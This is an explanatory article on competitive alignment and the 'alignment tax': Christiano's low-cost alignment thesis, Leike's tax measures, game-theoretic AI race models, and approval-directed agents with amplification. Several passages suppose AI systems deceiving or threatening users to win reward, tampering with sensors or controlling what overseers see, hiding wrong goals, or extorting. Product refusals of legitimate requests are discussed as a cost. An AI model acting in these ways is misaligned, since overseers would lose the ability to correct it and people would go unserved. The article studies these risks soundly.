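# Competitive alignment and the claim that aligning AI can be cheap

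## What the claim says and how the cost is measured

Competitive alignment is a standard for judging methods of making artificial intelligence do what people want. A method meets the standard if it produces a system that works nearly as well as the one the developer could have built without it, and costs little more. The claim that present-day machine learning can meet this standard goes back to Paul Christiano, who began arguing for it around 2015. Christiano has a doctorate in learning theory and ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021).

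Christiano's claim is about what he calls prosaic AI, which is powerful AI that developers build by extending current machine-learning methods, without new ideas about how intelligence works. "Prosaic" refers only to how the AI is built, so such a system could still outperform people at almost everything.

Christiano also uses "aligned" in a narrow sense. An AI system is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner wants them has made a mistake, but it is still aligned. An assistant that knows what its owner wants and works toward something else is not aligned, however competent it is. Because this definition separates motive from competence, one can ask how much competence a developer gives up to get the right motive.

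The worry that alignment might have a cost comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. In outcome-based training, the reward is a measured result, such as a game won or a program that passes its tests. This works where results are easy to measure, but much of what people want is hard to measure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgement instead. Developers start with a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Then people compare pairs or sets of the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward outputs that the reward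 model scores highly. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, describes roughly this sequence for the chat assistants of the time in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post in circulation by January 2023.

### The aim of "Scalable AI control"

Christiano set out his aim in a post on a blog funded by the Future of Life Institute, and the text survives on Arbital as *Scalable AI control*. By "AI control" he meant getting AI systems to do what we want, to the best of their abilities. He then restated the goal as making the gap between how well AI serves human values and how well it serves rival values as small as possible.

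On this view, a weak system that serves every purpose equally badly leaves no gap, and Christiano thought no gap was visible when he wrote. A gap could open later if developers become very good at building systems that pursue simple or easily measured objectives, and human values turn out to be neither simple nor easy to measure. The best available systems would then optimize rough proxies for what people want.

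Human values may be harder to satisfy than some simpler goal, in which case the comparison would show a gap even with perfect methods. Christiano therefore compares systems on the intermediate goals that agents with very different values all need to achieve, such as physical security. If an AI can pursue these goals for people as effectively as another AI can pursue them for itself, he considers the gap closed in the way that matters, because he thinks most catastrophes would come from losing the competition over these goals.

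The word "scalable" in the title adds a demand about the future. A scalable method keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. Two of Christiano's examples fail this test in opposite ways:

- Give a user a button that controls a learning system's reward, and let the user press it whenever the system does a task well. With weak systems this is fine. A world-class party planner trained this way, though, will produce the plan that looks best to the user, which may not be the best plan, and a still more capable system has reason to deceive or threaten the user into pressing the button.
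- Train a car to drive by copying an expert driver. However good the learning becomes, the car will never be much better than the expert. It will even copy the few hundred milliseconds that a person needs to react to brake lights, so a car that works out its own driving policy from a stated goal will overtake it.

The reward button gets worse at serving the user as the technology improves. The copied driver remains harmless enough and falls behind.

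Christiano would accept as scalable a technique that made future AI systems 1% harder to deploy, or one that took a constant amount of work to apply to each new problem. He would not accept one that relies on later researchers discovering insights nobody yet has, on an unknown and possibly large amount of further work, or on work that is large relative to the whole of AI research. The 1% is an illustration, and he does not derive it. His exclusion of techniques that depend on missing insights is firmer, because nobody can estimate how much work it would take to find an idea that does not exist yet.

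Christiano guessed that doing nothing at all would probably be enough to avoid trouble, since developers would learn to make AI do what they want at about the time they learned to make it do anything. But he compared himself to an engineer at a car company, who wouldn't stop designing safety features just because next year's model will surely include all reasonable ones.

### Three claims

Christiano (2017) drew the problem as a diagram in *Scalable AI control*, the slides for a January talk. A set of ingredients goes into a "benchmark AI", the unaligned system that a developer could build. The researcher's task is to find the procedure, marked "???" on the slide, that turns the same ingredients into an aligned AI nearly as efficient as the benchmark. Both properties must hold as the ingredients improve. Developers can be content with such a procedure, but they have an incentive to skimp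 on alignment if they lack one.

The low-tax thesis, as one may call the resulting position, contains three claims that can come apart:

1. Existence: for deep learning systems there are alignment methods that cost little.
2. Adoption: developers will use such methods because they cost little, even under competition and without a global agreement.
3. Persistence: the methods that developers adopt go on working as systems become more capable.

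The reward button shows why persistence needs separate evidence. It would have been cheap, any developer could have adopted it, and it would have worked, but only for weak systems. A cheap method that every company uses today could likewise fail on stronger systems. Low cost doesn't guarantee adoption either, since a company may not adopt even a nearly free safeguard if it sees no benefit in it.

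Not everyone working on AI risk accepted competitiveness as a requirement. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) contrasted Christiano, who wants aligned systems to compete with unaligned ones, with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with a gloomier view of prosaic AI, who had a narrower goal. A single careful project that only has to do one specific thing with its AI can tolerate inefficiency that would rule out a method meant for every company in a market.

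### The alignment tax

The cost is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* is from a talk Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* also names Yudkowsky as the originator and Christiano as the popularizer. By March 2022, OpenAI had used the phrase in its paper on InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained with human feedback.

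The meaning of "alignment tax" has widened. In the 2019 talk, the tax was a loss of competence or intelligence, and Wiktionary still defines it as a cost to capabilities. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, includes any extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned alternative, such as developers' time and computation. The wider sense is more useful here because a method that preserves a model's abilities can still be prohibitively slow or expensive to apply.

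LessWrong's entry describes the two extremes of the alignment tax. With no tax, aligning a system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. The entry also reports that Christiano divides the possible responses into two. Companies and governments can find the will to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it, which is the response the low-tax thesis relies on. Researchers could do this by improving the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by making the kinds now in wide use easier to align.

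### Leike's three taxes

Leike distinguishes three kinds of alignment tax. A performance tax is a drop in what the aligned model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researchers' time, computation, and payment for human feedback needed to align the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. He argues that all three discourage adoption, most of all where customers can easily switch to a competitor.

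Leike measures development costs in money and delays in months. He roughly estimates that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and that the delay was about nine months for the first pipeline and three for a later one. Researchers had usually reported performance losses as points lost on standard tests, but it is hard to say how much a three-point loss on a reading test matters. Leike proposes converting the loss into computation. If, to recover its lost performance on a task, the aligned model needs T% more computation when it answers, the tax on that task is T%.

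One way to use the extra computation is best-of-n sampling, drawing n answers and keeping the best. Suppose a company receives 100 requests. The unaligned model draws 100 answers, one for each. If the aligned model always needs the better of two, it draws 200, and the tax is 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four on 10% of its tasks. It draws one answer for each of 90 requests and four for each of the other 10, which makes 130 answers and a tax of 30%. Leike calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%, but that would be right only if the company threw away its first answer to each of the ten hard requests and then drew four new ones, for a total of 140.

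If p is the share of tasks that need the best of n answers, the tax is p(n − 1) when the first answer counts among the n and pn when it does not. Leike's two examples use different conventions, and always sampling twice would be a tax of 200% under the pn convention. His argument doesn't depend on the difference, but a comparison between two published taxes easily could.

The conversion has limits. Picking the best answer also takes computation, and extra sampling has to be able to recover the lost performance. Leike counts a product's refusal of legitimate requests because of safety restrictions as a performance tax, and he thinks this happened with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2. Drawing more samples may not overcome a firm refusal, and when it doesn't, the measure gives no finite number.

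The measured tax also depends on the baseline. Leike compares aligned models with pretrained ones, which, as he notes, aren't trying to help anyone. The tax is then often negative, meaning that alignment work made the product better. Most of OpenAI's customers, for example, preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. Christiano compares an aligned model with whatever unaligned system the same ingredients could yield, including one trained by every available means to be useful or profitable, with no attention to its motives. That baseline is harder to match, so a model with a negative tax on Leike's measure can have a positive one on Christiano's.

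### Competitiveness and the kind of race

Two earlier taxonomies divide competitiveness differently. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if developers can create it as soon as its rivals or not much later. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses two terms. An approach is performance-competitive if the finished system would fill the economic roles people want advanced AI to fill, and training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing that lead.

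| Burden on the aligned system | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works less well | Performance tax | Performance | Performance |
| Costs more to make | Development tax | Cost | Training |
| Costs more to run | Performance tax, once converted into computation | Cost | No separate term |
| Arrives later | Time-to-deployment tax | Date | Training |

The schemes also differ in whether they depend on competitors. Leike's taxes are amounts that a company could in principle calculate without looking at any competitor. Hubinger's training competitiveness depends on whether a team's lead is large enough for it to use the procedure, so the same procedure may pass for a team two years ahead of its rivals and fail for a team two months ahead.

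Kokotajlo wanted to show that the kind of race determines which shortfall makes a project lose. If reaching some level of ability sets off very rapid self-improvement inside one project, control of the future depends mostly on who gets there first, and a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price loses if it finishes 100 days late. If AI systems take over the economy gradually over several decades, a delay hardly matters, but small differences in price and quality have time to add up. If a few powerful factions spend years outmaneuvering one another, the quality of their AI advisers matters far more than the advisers' cost. He offered these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions.

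Leike also considers using AI systems to do alignment research, a use with almost no market. Suppose the computation for this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system. A 1,000% tax would add ten times that amount, bringing the total to 11%. A developer could plausibly bear that, although the same tax would make a commercial product unviable. The argument holds only if the next generation of systems does not have a much higher performance tax than the present one. Otherwise the taxes compound from each generation to the next.

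## Why a small cost would lead developers to adopt alignment

Christiano's case for a small alignment tax starts with what he expected to happen if the tax were large. In November 2016 he described a world in which developers have built powerful prosaic AI, most likely by reinforcement learning, but have no workable way to make it pursue what people want. His example was a profit-maximizing company run entirely by software. It could make and sell goods more cheaply than any human firm, and it could lobby, manipulate and extort more effectively. Christiano thought such companies would probably benefit people as long as the law could govern them, but he was pessimistic about what would happen once it no longer could.

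### The defection argument

People could respond to such systems by being careful. Christiano's argument is about why care might not last:

1. Everyone agrees not to let powerful systems act on their own, or to handicap them enough that people stay in control.
2. The handicap has a price, so any developer that skimps on the agreement gains an economic advantage. Some people may also defect because they would prefer a world run by such agents.
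3. The more powerful the systems are without the handicap, the more a defector gains.
4. If the gain is large enough, even a few defectors can rapidly overtake the honest majority.

He compared AI in this situation to nuclear weapons. He thought humanity could probably cope, but with a significant risk of trouble. The risk would be higher if AI progressed surprisingly fast, if politics were tense, if many separate groups were developing AI, or if there were already enough idle computing hardware for a new system to spread at once.

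The fourth step depends heavily on how much faster careless developers grow than careful ones. Suppose, using invented growth rates, that both groups start with equal resources, and the careless grow at 30% a year while the careful grow at 27%. After 20 years the careless hold about 61% of the total. If they start with only 5%, they need about 126 years to draw level. If they start with 5% but double every year, and the careful still grow at 27%, they draw level in six and a half years. So a small minority of careless developers overtakes the majority quickly only when being careful slows growth severely.

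Whether alignment slows growth or only lowers its starting point also matters. If careful developers begin with 10% less and then grow as fast as everyone else, the careless hold 52.6% of the total at the start and still hold 52.6% a century later. If alignment slows growth even slightly, the careless developers' share keeps rising toward 100%.

In a 2018 interview Christiano said that competitive pressure to develop AI was, in some sense, the only reason there was a problem. If property were perfectly secure, cautious people could keep what they owned, develop AI slowly and ignore everyone else. In practice, faster technological progress brings a larger share of the world's resources, partly because most of them are still unclaimed, so people who go slowly end up with a smaller share even if nobody uses force. He then partly retracted the claim, because most people want to be richer next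 year whether or not they have rivals, and guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large.

### The system to match

In his 2017 slides, Christiano called the system that has to match the unaligned benchmark an "aligned analog". Each kind of AI that works well needs its own. If researchers could not produce one, he expected unaligned AI to grow in influence. The remaining problem would be legal and political, and its difficulty would depend on how close researchers had come to producing one.

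Christiano described one benchmark in detail in March 2018. Its design resembles AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The system has three parts that train in parallel. The first learns to pick promising actions and estimate how well things will turn out, using a search through many possible sequences of actions. The second learns to predict what the system will observe after it acts. The third learns from human ratings how to score a sequence of actions and predicted observations. Christiano thought this system could plausibly outcompete people decisively if its networks were very powerful.

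He also thought it would be unsafe, for two reasons. The search looks for sequences that appear good to the people rating them, and controlling what those people see may be easier than making the world good. Training could also produce a network that has the wrong goals but earns high ratings until it encounters a situation unlike those in training. An aligned analog would have to avoid both faults and still plan nearly as well. Christiano expected more pressure to give up on aligned AI the further it fell short, so on his view competitiveness is a matter of degree.

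### How high a tax would a developer pay?

The defection argument explains why an expensive method would fail. A cheap method can succeed only if alignment is also worth something to the developer itself.

Let T be the tax, H the expected harm that alignment avoids, and q the share of that harm that the developer would bear. Leaving rivals aside, the developer gains by adopting the method if T < qH. Suppose, for illustration, that a product is worth 100 to the developer, alignment avoids an expected harm of 50, and the developer would bear 10% of that harm. The developer then gains only if the tax is below 5, while society as a whole gains at any tax below 50. The developer will therefore reject methods with a tax between 5 and 50, even though society would benefit from them.

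Now suppose there are ten such developers. Each unaligned product causes a harm of 50, the harms add up, and each developer bears a tenth of every harm, whoever caused it. One developer's payoffs are then as follows:

| What the developers do | Payoff at a tax of 8 | Payoff at a tax of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten align | 92 | 96 |
| The other nine align and this one doesn't | 95 | 95 |
| Only this one aligns | 47 | 51 |
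| Nobody aligns | 50 | 50 |

At a tax of 8, each developer does better by not aligning, whatever the others do, so without an agreement to align, all ten end up with 50 instead of 92. At a tax of 4, each does better by aligning, whatever the others do, so they adopt alignment without an agreement, as the low-tax thesis claims.

The example is generous because it assumes that the ten developers together bear all the harm. If most of the harm falls on the public, q is smaller and the ceiling is lower. The ceiling also depends on how much harm a developer expects, so a company that expects 5 when the true figure is 50 will pay no more than 0.5. However, customers may prefer the aligned product, as many did with models trained by RLHF. If the extra revenue covers the cost of alignment, a developer has reason to adopt it even without counting the avoided harm.

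The threshold also doesn't account for the possibility that a company could lose the market. If customers all move to whichever product is slightly better, a 3% loss of quality can cost a company far more than 3% of its revenue. Formal models of AI races represent this as a competition between developers for a prize.

### Races in which safety costs a chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a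 rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Complete safety always lowers a developer's score by one point, so how much that point matters depends on μ, the range of capability. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and the point lost to safety is small by comparison.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is easy to derive. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting an equally safe rival win. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when

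s = μ/(en).

Once μ reaches en, every team chooses complete safety without any agreement. With five teams and full enmity, this happens at μ = 5. At μ = 1, the same teams choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With more teams or more enmity, safety has to hold a team back less, relative to the effect of skill, before every team chooses complete safety.

This result is weaker when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing, about 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if each knows both. A leading team has a reason to cut precautions if it sees a rival close behind, and so does a team that knows it is weak. AI companies publish test results and can try each other's products, so they seem closer to the case in which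 each team knows both capabilities. Even in that case, reducing the competitive disadvantage of safety lowers the risk but does not eliminate it.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the safety tax into the model as a parameter of its own. Each player buys computation and divides it between performance and safety. If X<sub>p</sub> and X<sub>s</sub> are the two amounts, performance p and safety s are

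p = BX<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup> and s = AX<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>p<sup>−θ</sup>.

Here s is the odds that the player does not cause a disaster, and a player's chance of winning is its share of everyone's performance. A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how fast the returns grow. The tax is θ, and when it is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. It can also be zero or negative, for instance if customers will buy only self-driving cars that are both safe and good at driving.

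If a player doubles both kinds of spending, its safety is multiplied by 2<sup>α − θβ</sup>. When α and β are both 0.5, this doubling improves the odds of avoiding disaster by 19% if the tax θ is 0.5, and worsens them by 29% if θ is 2. This explains the main result for identical players, that cheaper computation makes the outcome safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it. A small enough tax therefore saves developers money and also means that growth in computing power improves safety instead of reducing it.

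Jensen and colleagues also studied the effect of subsidizing one player's computation. A very large subsidy brings the risk close to zero, because the rivals can hardly compete and the favored player can afford to spend on safety. A moderate subsidy can increase the risk. For example, when θ is low and every player can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive player is worse than subsidizing its rival, because the rival responds to the wider gap by cutting corners on safety. The researchers checked these results by solving the model numerically at a finite set of parameter values, but did not prove them in general.

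### When rivals still skimp

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which, unlike in the ten-developer example, a player's best choice depends on what the other does. Each of the two players is either always safe or always unsafe, and an unsafe player loses everything with probability r. Two safe players earn 59 each. Against a safe rival, an unsafe player earns 121.6 if it escapes the loss, so safety is the better choice only if r is at least 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, a safe player earns 5.4 and an unsafe one earns 68 if it escapes the loss, so safety is the better choice only if r is at least 0.921. Between those two values, each player does best by copying the other, so the pair can get stuck with both safe or both unsafe.

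These thresholds are high because safety reduces payoffs so much in this game. If skimping against a safe rival paid 65 instead of 121.6, a risk of about 9% would be enough to keep two safe players from skimping. This is only arithmetic on the game's payoffs, but it shows that a low alignment tax would reduce the risk needed to keep safe players safe. That change alone would not get two players who both began by skimping to switch to safety, because safety against an unsafe rival would still pay 5.4.

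*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate how much of the pressure to race comes from bearing only a share of the harm and how much comes from the prize. In Gan's model, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, while a rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend the period to 69 months. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe) by 0.083, yet each company refuses it. If impatience and its small share of the hazard were the only reasons, a company would refuse a month's delay only when the reduction was less than 0.0075. Gan attributes the difference to the contest for commercial leadership.

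If this is right, the ceiling qH is too simple for a winner-takes-most market, because even a company that bore the whole harm would still want to arrive first. The division between the two causes is less certain than it looks, though, because Gan assumes how fast the companies race, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that speed. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever the other two forces do not explain. The assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from another group's worked example, and Gan presents the whole calibration as illustrative.

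*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop, while safety advances at a fixed speed below their maximum. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is high enough, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at low levels only racing is.

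A small time tax does not always prevent racing. A firm that keeps pace with safety gives up a fraction 1 − g of its possible speed, so the time tax is tiny when g is close to 1. But in the version where the hazard rises in proportion to the firm's lead over safety, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough hazards, however close g comes to 1. At those hazards, a firm expects to gain so little from keeping pace with safety that even a tiny delay outweighs the benefit.

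Large harms do not guarantee caution either. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls such conditions the "suicide region", and in its model a large enough private liability removes them by raising q. The paper acknowledges that nobody could enforce the liability after an existential disaster, but argues that it would still deter companies beforehand. Liability seems unlikely to deter a company that expects never to face a court.

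### A tax that changes with capability

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the tax as a function of how capable a technology has become, rather than as a single number. He measures safety and capability by the work put into them, so a tax of 10% means developers put a tenth as much work into safety as into capability.

Some safety problems have a solution that remains cheap to apply. For example, builders can use fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings than anyone first intended. Others continue, as in computer security, where every new system gives attackers something new to try. Cotton-Barratt thinks many problems are a mixture, requiring a costly period of research and then a smaller permanent expense.

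He guesses that developers' willingness to pay depends most on how high the tax peaks, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and where the tax finally settles. He expects a relatively easy time if safety never requires more than 0.1% of capability spending, but expects to need "some very serious coordination" if it requires 1,000 times as much. A developer may therefore abandon a method even if its average tax is low. For example, a method that costs 2 for ten years and 40 for one year has an average tax below 6, but a developer with a ceiling of 20 will drop it in the year it costs 40, which may well be the most dangerous year.

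The highest alignment tax a developer will accept may also rise as systems become more capable, because more capable systems can do more harm and the developer has more to lose. But a company cannot lose more than everything it has. Once it already stands to lose that much, the prospect of further harm to the rest of the world does not raise the limit, while the tax can keep rising.

Developers may be able to afford very expensive safeguards if they need them for only a few tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, specialized agents for the tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which make up fewer than 1% of the total. If a safe agent costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one and handles 0.5% of equally sized tasks, it adds 9.5% to the total bill. Using it for every task would add 1,900%. This weakens the objection that any company using expensive safeguards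 will lose its customers to a cheaper rival. However, developers would need a reliable way to identify the dangerous tasks in advance, and an ordinary agent with harmful goals could still cause harm on a task that looked harmless.

### Would an unaligned system win by cutting corners?

Even if aligning an AI system took no extra resources, aligned systems would still have one disadvantage. Kokotajlo points out that, among many competing systems, at least one unaligned system will be willing to cut ethical corners that the aligned ones won't. Better training can't remove this disadvantage, because refusing to cut those corners is part of being aligned. The objection extends an older worry that in extremely competitive economies, efficient machines would gradually crowd out art, leisure and everything else people value for its own sake.

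His reply is that the gains from cutting corners may be small, though he doesn't estimate them. If they are small, they matter only where competition over price and performance is extremely intense. Christiano's example of a profit-maximizing company suggests that the size of the gains depends on law enforcement, since extortion pays very well where nobody can punish it and poorly where the authorities catch most offenders. Law enforcement could keep the gains small for as long as it can cope with the systems in question.

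The effect of a small disadvantage also depends on the kind of race, so it differs among the three scenarios Kokotajlo used to separate performance, price and delay. If one project improves itself very rapidly and takes control, small advantages have no time to add up. When two sides start equal and one grows at 30% a year and the other at 27%, the faster side has only about 50.2% of the total after 100 days. A project loses this race through delay, so an alignment method could be expensive and still succeed if it was quick. Kokotajlo thought that amplification, in which people use copies of a model to help train its successor, might suit this case, because a project on the verge of such power could attract enough investment to cover the cost.

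If AI took over the economy gradually, developers would have years to get a slow-to-develop alignment method right. Kokotajlo's candidate was value learning, training the best available systems to have human values. He expected it to take a long time to develop but then to sacrifice little in price or performance. However, if the economy changes over decades, developers who cut corners also have decades to benefit from doing so.

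A method that makes AI avoid large effects on the world would be a serious handicap in the struggle between a few factions, because a leader's adviser has to have large effects to be useful. The same method might do well in the ordinary economy of the gradual scenario. Kokotajlo called these judgements of particular methods "hot takes", and they mainly show how much a method's competitiveness can depend on the kind of race.

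He suggested that the best hope might be a race in which timing matters moderately, so that developers have enough time to align their systems but unaligned rivals have too little time to benefit from skipping that work. If two equal sides grew at 30% and 27% a year, the faster one would hold only about 53% of the total after five years.

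## Could agents trained on approval or imitation match agents trained on outcomes?

Models of AI races take the size of the alignment tax as given. For deep learning, that size depends heavily on whether developers can do without outcome-based training. Christiano thought a system trained on examples of what people do, or on people's opinions of its proposed actions, would have nearly the same abilities as one trained on outcomes, as long as copies of the system helped those people judge.

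### Why outcome-based training is hard to match

A developer who trains on outcomes needs to know very little about how to do the task. Nobody has to understand why an action worked, so the system can find actions that no person would have thought of. Feedback also takes almost no effort to produce when a program can compute the result. OpenAI's post introducing amplification gives the score in a game of Go as an example.

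As with Christiano's benchmark system, the danger is that controlling what people see may be easier than making the world good. He expected the danger to grow as systems improved, because people could no longer follow the reasons for individual actions and would have to judge by the recorded results. He thought that even if a system with only human ability planned to corrupt the sensors, perhaps with help from an outside attacker, people would struggle to detect the plan. Outcome-based training reinforces any behavior that earns the reward, including undetected tampering.

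Rewarding the system for leaving people in control would require measuring control, and people can feel in control while acting on false information.

Christiano's alternatives do not reward the agent for results. In a post on Arbital he called such agents "act-based", because they aim to take the action that the user would approve of, choose or prefer now. He thought they would be robust to some kinds of error, because an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of killing, whereas a slightly wrong long-term goal could make killing useful.

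### Copying a person

To train by imitation, a developer records what an expert observes and does, then trains a model to predict the expert's next action. The system then takes the action the model predicts. Since no reward depends on the result, training gives the system no incentive to tamper with a measurement.

In Christiano's example, a car trained to copy an expert driver performs worse than it could because it also copies the driver's slow reactions. At 30 meters per second, roughly highway speed, a car with a 0.3-second delay travels nine meters before it reacts. More recordings or a better learning algorithm would only make the car reproduce the delay more exactly.

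This ceiling applies to the quality of each decision. An imitator may still cost far less than the expert, and thousands of copies can work at once. A developer can also raise the ceiling by recording better decisions, for example by training a model to immediately give the answer an expert reaches after a week. But the imitator is still limited by the expert's best answer, and a rival system trained on outcomes isn't.

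Hubinger thinks that imitating human language, including images and video, could probably produce competitive systems for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. If he is right, being limited to human performance is a smaller handicap for an AI that advises a company than for one that drives its trucks. Hubinger's judgement is mainly about how efficiently such systems learn. Whether human-quality advice would be good enough depends on how much better an outcome-trained rival's advice is.

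### Acting on approval

Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in a 2014 essay, preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. He imagined an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur is trained on Hugh's ratings of some actions and learns to predict his ratings of others, so Hugh doesn't have to be present when Arthur acts and can oversee many Arthurs at once.

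When Arthur is trained on Hugh's approval, Hugh only has to recognize a good action, which is often easier than thinking of one. Arthur can therefore propose actions that an imitator of Hugh never would. But Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the less capable of the two limits how good his decisions can be. When Arthur plays chess, for example, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good.

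Christiano suggests several ways to raise this limit. Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a second, and he can use computers and assistants. He can also rate much smaller steps. In chess, he could rate Arthur's choices about which line of play to examine next, and the final move would result from billions of such choices. The resulting player could be much stronger than Hugh. Christiano also lists hindsight, although an overseer who waits to see how an action turned out is close to rewarding outcomes again.

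Performance and safety also depend on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano proposes making the ratings reflect the stakes. If Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for staying put and 0 for a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying put has 0.999, so Arthur stays put.

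Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If the overseer, Hugh, is bored and rates carelessly, the agent, Arthur, will do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. By contrast, a powerful agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from him. Failing gracefully makes an error less dangerous, but a developer would still lose money on careless work.

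Christiano was cautiously optimistic that approval-directed agents could match goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer. He was less sure that anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent that didn't develop internal goals. For example, an agent called Arthur might pursue the goal of predicting his overseer, Hugh, well, and run calculations for that purpose. Christiano proposed that Arthur choose even his internal steps by Hugh's approval, but guessed that whether this was realistic would depend on how AI developed.

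### The particle-accelerator dilemma

Christiano illustrated the central difficulty with the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see whether it works, which is a return to outcome-based training, or reject it and give up this design along with every other good idea that people can't understand.

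Suppose the best design the overseer understands is worth 6, and the AI has found one worth 10. An overseer who rejects the AI's design loses 4. An overseer who approves any design with an impressive argument gains the 4, but would also approve a design worth −50 if the argument for it were as impressive.

As a compromise, people often trust a method because similar methods have worked before. Christiano considered this reasoning too important to leave out, because an overseer who refuses to use it will reject many actions that work for reasons nobody has discovered. But it also brings back the danger of choosing actions that only appear to work. Suppose a company has an imperfect detector of attacks on its network and tries many defenses. One of them happens to make the detector report no attack while an attack is going on. This defense will appear to have an excellent record, so the company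 will use it again.

How much does the overseer have to understand? Christiano gave a condition in *AI control on the cheap*, another post on Arbital. Let A(a) be the rating that action a receives, and V(a) its real value to the people the system serves. The agent has to estimate both from its evidence e. Approval costs nothing in performance if, for every action and all possible evidence,

E[A(a) | e] = E[V(a) | e],

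where E stands for the expected value. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected rating will then pick the one with the highest expected real value.

The overseer can meet this condition without knowing everything relevant to the task. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and neither the overseer nor the agent has any evidence about which. The overseer's ignorance does no harm, because the agent couldn't have chosen better. But if the agent has worked out where the diamond is, the overseer must be able to work it out too, or the ratings will not favor the right box. In the accelerator case, the agent has evidence about the physics that the overseer cannot use, so the condition fails.

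### Helping the overseer with copies of the model

Christiano's answer was amplification. The overseer gets help from several copies of the AI and so doesn't have to match it alone. In the simplest version, which Hubinger calls imitative amplification, training goes as follows:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
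3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the next model to give that combined answer directly. This step is called distillation.
5. The person repeats the process with copies of the new model, which can now answer harder questions.

Distillation could make the method competitive. Suppose each question splits into ten subquestions, each of those into ten more, and so on for four levels. Answering every subquestion separately would take 11,110 answers. With distillation, each round of training needs only ten answers from the previous model for each question. After four rounds, if training has worked perfectly, one run of the model replaces all 11,110 answers.

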